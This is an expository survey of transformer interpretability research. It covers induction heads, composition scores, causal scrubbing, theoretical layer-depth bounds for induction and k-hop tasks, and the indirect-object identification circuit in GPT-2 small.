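The composition score is less reliable in larger models. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that heads known to work together in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They split each head's matrices into 64 components, each with one input direction and one output direction, and scored the components separately. One or two components stood out in their examples of Q- and V-composition, but none did between a previous-token head and an induction head. One plausible reason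 is that the label has to distinguish tens of thousands of possible tokens, which would take many directions.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the composition score's emphasis on a few directions with large weights. It proposes the projection kernel, which ignores the size of the weights and measures how much the heads' subspaces overlap. In a two-layer model, the kernel identified the connections from both of the main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, whereas the composition score identified only one. In GPT-2 small, the kernel also linked previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads.

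A strong connection in the weights shows that one head can read another's output, but not what the pair does with it. Elhage and colleagues tested the heads' behaviour by drawing a sequence of tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeating it three times, so that knowing which words usually go together would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. This rules out familiar phrases as the explanation, but more than one mechanism could produce the same attention pattern.

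The term "induction head" has since acquired a behavioural meaning alongside the mechanistic one from small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as heads that attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit. In *some common confusion about induction heads*, an interpretability researcher warns that the two definitions rest on different evidence. A high score on repeated text does not prove that a head uses K-composition.

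Elhage and colleagues tested the mechanism itself by checking eigenvalues. Their theory requires the OV circuit to copy tokens and the table W to match each token with itself, so both matrices should map tokens back to themselves. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A positive eigenvalue in the OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two matrices, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where the eigenvalues of both matrices are positive.

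The researchers considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. The bug makes this concern a little stronger, since the faulty score was already sensitive to matching. But a norm doesn't depend on sign, so selecting heads with a large norm should not favour positive eigenvalues.

They also acknowledge that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the −1 on its diagonal means the first token lowers its own score.

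### Testing the textbook account

These checks don't measure how much of an induction head's effect on the predictions the simple mechanism explains. Redwood's researchers measured this with a method called causal scrubbing. They hypothesize which connections matter, then replace the signals in all the others with signals from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

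The researchers studied a model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. One first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and two second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. They scored the model's predictions only after tokens for which a simple repetition rule predicts the next token better, on average, than fixed word-pair statistics. They chose these positions by the current token alone, so the sample includes cases where repetition gives the wrong answer.

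On this sample, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text and everything else ran normally. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

The textbook account makes a claim about each of the induction heads' inputs. The queries come only from the current token's embedding, and the values only from the embedding of the token the head attends to. The keys come only from the previous-token head, which always looks one place back. Tested alone, these claims recovered 51%, 90% and 79% of the gap, respectively. Together they recovered only 35%. The researchers then refined the hypothesis in several steps:

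| What the induction heads may read | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads running normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
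| Last three tokens, with three heads treated as attending to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with common exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest single gain came from the queries. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads evidently use these copies as well as the original embedding. Attention patterns from another text are enough to capture this, because the first-layer heads attend to the current token to some extent in every text.

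Induction heads also match more than one token. The model's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name recurs, the head can find "ley" more reliably if it matches both preceding tokens, "D" and "urs". A window of three tokens captured nearly all of this effect.

Three other first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token, such as all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Identical tokens have identical embeddings, so this has the same effect as attending only to the current token. Attention patterns taken from another text don't reproduce this effect, because the copies are in different positions. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally raised the total to 91%, but that hypothesis explains little about what the heads do. A more specific hypothesis, which treats the three heads as if they attended only to the current token,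 still recovered 86%.

The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the token just before, either. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Adding a rule for a few such exceptions, involving quotation marks and common words like "a" and "to", brought the more specific hypothesis to 89%.

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 36%, and the measured joint score is 35%. This suggests that poor queries, keys and values each weaken the heads roughly independently, so moderate errors in all three combine into a large one.

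The 35% score is therefore not evidence that induction needs less depth. The refinements recover more of the gap by giving the induction heads more input from the first layer. Not all of this input is essential. A head that attends to the current token adds no information from other positions, so another model might work with the embedding alone, but information about earlier neighbours has to come from another position.

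Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, reached similar conclusions with a stricter test. They used a two-layer model of the same design and scored every token in the opening passages of 100,000 texts. Any rise or fall in a token's loss counted against a hypothesis, so errors could not cancel. The textbook account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through first-layer heads that read the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, and adding a three-token window raised it to 55.2%.

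Part of the remainder came from a different function, "parroting", in which one of the two induction heads raises the probability of earlier tokens that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, cutting the paths outside the induction hypothesis made the model worse at predicting repeats of "Bat" and "Newport". Adding the paths for parroting brought the total to 73.5%.

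In principle, parroting needs only one head, because the head can recognize the tokens to copy by their own embeddings. The total effect of an induction head can therefore be larger than the model's gain from composition.

### Matching by meaning in larger models

The table W can also match tokens that are not identical. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The paper described the residual stream as a sum of features, which are directions that correspond to recognizable properties of the text, and used this to split each attention score into products of a query feature and a key feature.

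One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis with frozen attention patterns had shown that the "Sally" token drove the prediction, but not why the model attended to it. The new method revealed heads that carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features for "last token was Aunt". Unlike a purely positional previous-token head, these heads also respond to meaning, because a query feature for first names interacts with a key feature for titles that precede names.

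At the final "Aunt", later heads attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", but only in the roughly 3–10% of heads most involved. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". This is direct causal evidence that the keys matter in a production model, though it comes from a single prompt.

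Several matches can also contribute to the same attention score. If the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "token after Mary". Query and key features for the names of aunts and uncles independently add to the score.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) showed that in the same model, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One of these middle-layer heads matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because the query represents a vowel sound at the end of a line and the key represents a line break after a similar sound. The head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. The looser matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and the key still depends on what came before the attended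 token.

Induction heads also differ in which successor they attend to when a token has had several. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, Saanum (2025) found that some heads attend most to the most recent successor and others to the earliest. Some also use what preceded the current token, much like the three-token matching in Redwood's model.

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of always predicting the next token, offer a further check on this reasoning. In an ordinary model, the embedding of the current token can supply the query, but at a blank that token is hidden, so the query has to come from the neighbours. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that these models use first-layer heads to build both the query and the key. For induction heads that match on the preceding token, the previous-token head makes the largest contribution at both the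 blank and the position that holds the answer. The later head therefore combines Q- and K-composition.

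## Could a single layer do the same job?

In an ordinary one-layer model, no single attention score can pick out the token that induction should copy, but the model might still find the right answer by combining many heads. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that any such solution must grow in proportion to the length of the text, while a two-layer solution can stay small.

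### A game between Alice and Bob

In the version of the task that Sanford and colleagues study, the model must output, for every token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. It has to be right on every possible input.

The one-layer transformer in the proof is less restricted than a real one. Its queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and an arbitrary function, which stands in for the MLP layer, converts the heads' combined output into the answer. The only limits are the number of heads (h), the number of entries in each vector (m) and the bits of precision in each entry (p). The theorem is that hmp = Ω(n) for a text of n tokens, so the product has to grow at least in proportion to n.

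The proof turns any such model into a strategy for a game called INDEX. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k, which Alice doesn't know. She sends Bob one message, and he must name the i-th bit of her string. Her message needs at least k bits, because with fewer there would be fewer possible messages than strings, and two strings would share a message. If Bob's number is a position where those two strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one.

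To play the game with a transformer, Alice and Bob take turns writing its input. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants, the i-th, and "0" before each of Alice's other bits. The text ends with another "?", so it has n = 2k + 1 tokens. The only earlier "?" comes just before the i-th bit, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit.

Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second one. The input is

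0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

with Alice's bits in positions 2, 4 and 6. The token after the earlier "?" is 0, which is Alice's second bit.

### What Alice has to send

Neither player knows the whole input, so neither can run the model alone. But at the final position, each head's output is a weighted average, which splits into a part for each player:

(A + B) / (Z_A + Z_B)

A is the sum of the value vectors at Alice's positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and Z_A is the sum of those exponentials. B and Z_B are the same sums for Bob's positions and the final "?".

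In a one-layer model, Alice can compute her part without knowing anything about Bob's. The query comes from the final "?", which is the same in every game, and the key and value at each of her positions depend only on her own bit and its position. She sends Bob the m numbers in A/Z_A and one more, the logarithm of Z_A. Bob combines them with his own sums to get the head's output. Sanford and colleagues show that if Alice rounds her numbers to 3p binary places, Bob's result is off by at most 2⁻ᵖ, which is within the model's precision.

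Alice does this for all h heads, so her whole message takes at most C·h·m·p bits, where C is a fixed constant. INDEX requires at least k bits, and k = (n − 1)/2, so

hmp ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

A single head can solve the three-bit game, and its solution makes it easier to see where the resource demands arise. The head attends equally to all seven tokens, and its value vectors have two entries. In the first entry, Alice's bits contribute 1, 2 and 4 if they are ones and 0 if they are zeros. In the second, Bob's "?" contributes 1, 2 or 3, depending on which bit it precedes. All other values are zero. For the input above, A is (5, 0) and Z_A is 3, while B is (0, 2) and Z_B is 4, so the head outputs (5, 2)/7. The output function multiplies this by 7, writes 5 in binary as 101 and picks the second digit, 0.

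This head works by packing Alice's entire string into one number. Each additional bit doubles the largest value the head must represent, so the precision must grow with the length of the string. The model could instead spread the bits over more entries or more heads, but the total storage would still have to grow.

### Two layers and the limits of the theorem

The proof fails for two layers because of K-composition. A previous-token head in the first layer adds each of Bob's tokens to the position of the bit that follows it. The second layer's keys at Alice's positions then depend on Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her sums alone.

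Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads h, constant width m and precision p that grows only with log n, if the vocabulary is no larger than the text length n. When the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the one-layer lower bound on hmp rises a thousandfold, while the two-layer requirement roughly doubles.

For models of ordinary size, however, the theorem rules out much less than its title suggests. A layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 and 16-bit numbers has

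hmp = 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288

In a context of 1,024 tokens, Alice can have at most 511 bits. Even with C = 1, her message would have room for 24 times as many. With the rounding used in the proof, C is at least 3, so the bound would not exclude this layer until the context exceeded about 70,000 tokens. (The theorem takes m to be the full width of the embeddings, which would make hmp larger still. A standard head averages vectors of only 64 numbers before the output matrix expands them, so 64 is enough for Alice's message.)

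The bound therefore limits how a one-layer solution can scale, but does not by itself rule one out at this size. Such a solution may still be impossible, because a real MLP layer may be unable to unpack what the heads have stored. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) addresses this problem for a related task, in which one token gives the position of another and the model must report the token at that position. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer with small vectors and a small output MLP cannot do this on long inputs, even with unlimited precision. The model could pack everything into one very precise number, but the MLP would be too small to extract the right digit.

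Training could also fail to find a solution that exists. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which Bietti and colleagues struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. However, a model can predict many repeated words without solving the task exactly, since copying earlier words needs only one head.

Whether one layer is enough also depends on the task. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), similar arguments show that small one-layer models cannot recognize correctly nested brackets. But Adhikari found that a one-layer model can solve a simplified version of indirect-object identification.

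### Keys that include the previous token

If the missing information in the key is what prevents induction in one layer, then supplying it should be enough to make induction possible. The researchers behind *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested this with a small change to the architecture, which they call smeared keys. Each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

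new key at j = σ(α) × key at j + (1 − σ(α)) × key at j − 1

The model learns a separate number α for each head, and the function σ converts it to a fraction between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its original key.

In "Mrs Dursley sighed. Then Mrs", a head with σ(α) close to 0 gives "Dursley" a key that comes almost entirely from "Mrs". The query at the final "Mrs" matches that key. Smearing leaves the values unchanged, so the head copies "Dursley". An intermediate mixture would work less well, because the first "Mrs" would also partly match the query.

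The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models gain little from the extra context. With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual.

This is better evidence than a comparison between one-layer and two-layer models, which differ in many other ways. Smearing adds only one parameter per head and no second attention layer. The evidence about induction heads is still indirect, because the measure covers all kinds of learning from context. The researchers also caution against strong conclusions about large models, where smearing made less difference and other mechanisms may contribute.

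Induction requires information to move twice, first from each token to the next and then from the matching position to the end of the text. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output, so a standard transformer needs two attention layers. Smeared keys build the first move into the architecture, so induction can follow a path through only one head, even though the prediction still depends on both moves.

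Smearing also invalidates the argument about Alice's message. The key at each of her positions would include part of the key for Bob's preceding token, as it does after a previous-token head has run.

### Matching more tokens does not take more layers

Induction heads in trained models often match the last two or three tokens rather than just one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for a match of any fixed length.

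The task is to predict the next symbol in a Markov chain of order k, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last k symbols. The model isn't given these probabilities, so it has to estimate them by finding where the same k symbols occurred earlier and counting what came next. Earlier constructions needed either three layers with one head each or two layers with a number of heads that grew with k.

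In the new construction, the first-layer head reads the previous k tokens at once and weights them in the ratio 3 : 9 : 27 and so on, with the most distant token weighted most. These ratios preserve the order of the tokens in a single vector. For example, in the text "Mr Dursley sighed. Later, Mr Dursley", "Dursley" is again split into "D", "urs" and "ley". If k is 3, the head at "sighed" writes a mixture of 3 parts "ley", 9 parts "urs" and 27 parts "D", which will serve as the key.

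The query at the final "ley" must describe the same three tokens in the same proportions, but the head there has read the three tokens before "ley". Its mixture is 3 parts "urs", 9 parts "D" and 27 parts "Mr". The MLP layer between the two attention layers corrects this by removing "Mr" and adding 1 part "ley". It can identify "Mr" as the oldest token because its 27 parts outweigh the other 12 combined. This leaves "ley", "urs" and "D" in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9, which is the same as 3 : 9 : 27. After normalization, the query and key match exactly, and the second-layer head attends to "sighed".

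Using fewer layers and heads requires more precise parameters. The number of bits each parameter needs grows with k and with the logarithm of the text's length. The head in the three-bit game similarly needed more precision for a longer string.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. The paper's proof that training finds them covers only chains of order 1, in a simplified model with most of its parts fixed in advance. In an experiment with chains of order 3, a trained two-layer model developed a similar pattern. Its first-layer head attended only to the three previous tokens, with increasing weights.

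### Following one match to the next

A longer match needs no more depth because the first-layer head can read all the tokens in parallel. The situation is different when each match determines where the next search begins. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, study this as the k-hop induction task. In the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

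the final "a" last occurred in sixth place, where "b" followed it. That "b" is the answer for one hop. For two hops, the model continues from there: the previous "b" is in fourth place, and "c" comes after it, so the answer is "c".

Following the chain one link at a time would take a number of layers proportional to k, but a transformer can use fewer because every position can work on its own part of the chain at the same time. Two layers are enough for each position to find the position one hop away. In the third layer, each position can look up what that other position found, which takes it two hops. The fourth layer extends this to four hops and the fifth to eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers suffice for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down, with one head per layer and a constant width. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen hops.

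They also trained small transformers, with 500,000 to 5 million parameters, on sequences of 100 tokens drawn from four symbols. Each extra layer roughly doubled the longest chain the models could follow with few errors. Four-layer models followed chains of up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16, the most the researchers tested. The attention patterns closely matched intermediate steps of the chain, which suggests that the models had learned something like the theoretical construction.

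The number of steps in a task is therefore a poor guide to the number of layers it needs. A short path can carry out a long chain of reasoning steps if earlier layers have already combined those steps in pairs. A one-layer model can also perform more steps by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least k such tokens for k hops, unless the model is very large.

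### Can fewer layers follow the chain?

Whether transformers need about log k layers depends partly on an unproved assumption about parallel computers, the 1-vs-2-cycles conjecture. It concerns a large number of machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory for the whole input. According to the conjecture, these machines need at least on the order of log n rounds to tell whether a network of n points forms one ring or two rings of half the size.

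Sanford and colleagues proved that such machines can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds if the model's width times its number of heads grows more slowly than the length of the text. A transformer that solved k-hop induction in far fewer than log k layers would therefore let these machines solve the ring problem faster than the conjecture allows. The conclusion applies when k grows as a power of the text length, up to its square root, and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k.

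The conjecture remains unproved. Chang and Quek still relied on it in October 2026, in *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation*, and described it as "widely-believed". A proof would be difficult because it would separate two broad classes of problems. According to *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025), the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that at least one problem needs only logarithmic memory but cannot be solved by these machines in fewer than a logarithmic number of rounds.

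In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a result about a different kind of chain without relying on a conjecture. The input contains L lookup tables, and the model must use the result from each table to find the right entry in the next. Each step after the first also needs a piece of a query that comes at the end of the text. Earlier positions have no access to the query, so they can't combine their steps in advance as they can in k-hop induction, where each hop depends only on the text before it.

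For any fixed L, a transformer with L + 1 layers can solve this task while remaining very small, but one with L layers has to grow as a power of the text length n. The exponent is tiny. For two layers, the theorem excludes only models in which the number of heads times their dimension times their precision is at most n^(1/256). With a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, so the theorem excludes no two-layer model of practical size. Like the one-layer bound, it shows how requirements grow as texts become very long.

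Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, instead count heads. They proved that k heads in a single attention layer without an MLP cannot solve the (k + 1)-hop task, however wide or precise the heads are. For one head and two hops, the proof uses inputs that encode two bits, x and y:

| x | y | Input | After one hop | After two hops |
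|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The right answer is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The head's preference for 0 over 1 is the difference between the two logits, which is a fraction with a positive denominator. Its sign therefore depends only on the numerator, N. This is a sum with one term for each token, and no token depends on more than one of the two bits. For any such sum,

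N(0,0) + N(1,1) = N(0,1) + N(1,0)

If one head answered all four inputs correctly, the left side would be at least zero and the right side negative, so no single head can do it. With k heads, putting the fractions over a common denominator gives products of k factors, each depending on at most one bit. No product can involve all k + 1 bits, so a similar cancellation follows.

The theorem applies to two or more hops, but the same argument also shows that a single head can't do ordinary induction. In Alice and Bob's game with two bits, suppose Alice's string is always 01 or 10. One bit then determines her string, and another determines Bob's choice. The right answer again depends on whether these two bits agree, and each token depends on only one of them.

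This does not extend to a layer with 12 heads, because the theorem rules out such a layer only for chains of 13 hops or more. The absence of an MLP also matters, since an output function that can unpack a precise number would let one head succeed, as in the three-bit game. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether there is a specific task that a few layers can do with a moderate number of heads, but that a single layer can do only with exponentially many.

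## How does GPT-2 small chain its heads to identify an indirect object?

Induction needs two heads in series, and in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer chain in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their main example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification (IOI).

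GPT-2 small is good at identifying indirect objects. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit Wang and colleagues describe does roughly this, using different heads for different steps.

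### Path patching

They found the circuit by starting at the output and working backwards. At each stage they looked for the heads that directly affect the parts they had already found, using a method they introduced and named path patching. It measures what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the logits, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. The method takes four runs of the model:

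1. Run the original sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run a second sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names, and store those outputs too. No name appears twice in this sentence, so it has no right answer.
3. Run the original sentence again with every head held at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the second sentence. Record what the receiver now computes.
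4. Run the original sentence once more with the recorded values in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute as usual.

If the logit difference drops, the connection from sender to receiver carried information that the model uses for the task. The third run holds all other heads fixed, so the change can't reach the receiver through another head. It can still pass through MLP layers, which are recomputed, so a "direct" connection here means one with no other head in between. Later attention patterns are free to change in the fourth run, so path patching can detect Q- and K-composition.

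### From the answer back to the early layers

Wang and colleagues first took the logits as the receiver. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, caused large drops. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. At the final "to", these heads, which the researchers call name movers, give the indirect object an average of 59% of their attention. The heads also copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name's vector through the OV matrix of one of these heads and on to the logits, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

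Patching two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference instead. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when they are wrong.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". The values seemed only to copy the name. The keys at "Mary" also seemed unlikely to explain it, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before either name has been repeated. That left the queries at the final "to". Using path patching, they found four heads that affect these queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. From "to", these heads give about half their attention to the second "John", and their output makes the name movers attend less to the subject of the sentence. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition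 heads, with S for subject. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads' output depends on the position of the first "John", although they don't attend to it. Other heads must therefore bring this information to the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads can read it through their values. Patching those values revealed two pairs of heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, so they are duplicate-token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do.

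Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" showed that they rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. Patching the induction heads' queries had no significant effect, so they seem to use K-composition, like induction heads in two-layer models.

| Class | Main heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
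| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | logits |

The longest chain runs through four heads:

previous-token head → (K) induction head → (V) S-inhibition head → (Q) name mover → logits

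The branch through the duplicate-token heads has three:

duplicate-token head → (V) S-inhibition head → (Q) name mover → logits

The longer chain uses all three types of composition, but only the name mover carries "Mary" to the end of the sentence. With frozen attention patterns, the prediction would therefore count as a path through one head.

Some of these links have less support than others. Wang and colleagues checked the early heads on random token sequences. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest on the induction pattern. But Wang and colleagues did not analyse the weights of the induction heads as Elhage and colleagues had done, or confirm that the duplicate-token heads copy positions. The full circuit also includes three heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9)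 that affect the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

### The position signal and the token signal

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads use two signals to reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The token signal carries the name itself, so the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the location of the first "John", so they attend less to that position whatever name is there.

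To separate them, they ran altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence has moved, so only the position signal is inverted. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in the original sentence inverts both signals. Putting random names in the same places keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Combinations of these changes give six cases, with these average logit differences:

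| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the token variable is 0 for random names. The formula's average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. By this formula, the position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Inverting both signals gives "John" almost as large a lead as "Mary" normally has, so changing the output of four heads is enough to reverse the answer.

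The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Altering this signal in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop, so the token signal must come mostly from elsewhere. The simplest source is the second "John", which the S-inhibition heads attend to. If so, the token signal needs only two heads in series, while the position signal needs three or four.

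The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output in an unusual way, as a pointer to the first "John" rather than as a prediction that "went" comes next. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes the position, but the encoding seems to be relative. Lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the same distance between the two occurrences of the subject barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

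Later work suggests that the signal also depends on the order of the names. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. To explain an attention weight, they split its score into contributions from earlier components, then removed the largest one by one until the weight fell below a threshold. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clear groups, one for sentences that mention the indirect object first and one for sentences that mention the subject first. The groups shared many signals, but those reaching the query of name mover 9.9 pointed in partly opposite directions. One would expect this if the signal distinguishes the first name from the second, because the name to avoid is in a different position in each group.

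In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, writes the matching feature at "to", which causes head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object comes first, the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model wrote the labels, and they are only suggestive because 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their label fitted. But the tracing itself indicates that the name movers' keys matter as well as their queries.

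### How much the circuit explains

The full circuit has 26 heads: the 13 in the table, the three less distinct ones, the two negative name movers and eight backup heads. Each head counts only at particular positions, so the circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. To test it, Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running and replaced all other head outputs with their averages over sentences that used the same template but had three different names. These averages preserved the grammar but not the information about which name was repeated. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

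This number depends on what replaces the missing outputs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same circuit on a scale from 0 (an empty circuit) to 1 (the full model). It scored 0.96 when they replaced the missing outputs with averages, but only 0.64 when they used outputs from individual three-name sentences.

A high score also doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with only the 13 heads in the table, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. It came closer than the 26-head circuit, even though it left out heads that clearly affect the output. They therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of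 heads or whole classes. But when a search algorithm chose the heads to maximize the disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what these sets had in common. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this search.

They also removed heads from the circuit to check that each was needed. The intact circuit had a logit difference of 2.62. This fell to 1.31 without the two previous-token heads, 0.97 without the four induction heads, 0.60 without the three duplicate-token heads and 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads. Losing either chain removes more than half of the effect, so the circuit relies on both the three-head chain and the four-head one. These figures apply to the isolated circuit, where no outside head can compensate.

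If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the text, so that "Mary" also appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. When both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The results matched the prediction, though the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

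The circuit explains the model's ordinary mistakes much less well than its right answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of the 100,000 sentences that Zhang and colleagues generated. The 26-head circuit agreed with more than 99% of the model's right answers but only 15% of its wrong ones. On most of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for parts missing from the circuit. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a new set of sentences, and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed, and most of these involved the link between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Changing only the part of the name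 movers' queries that comes from the S-inhibition heads' attention to the repeated subject made the original circuit reproduce 120 of the 137 errors.

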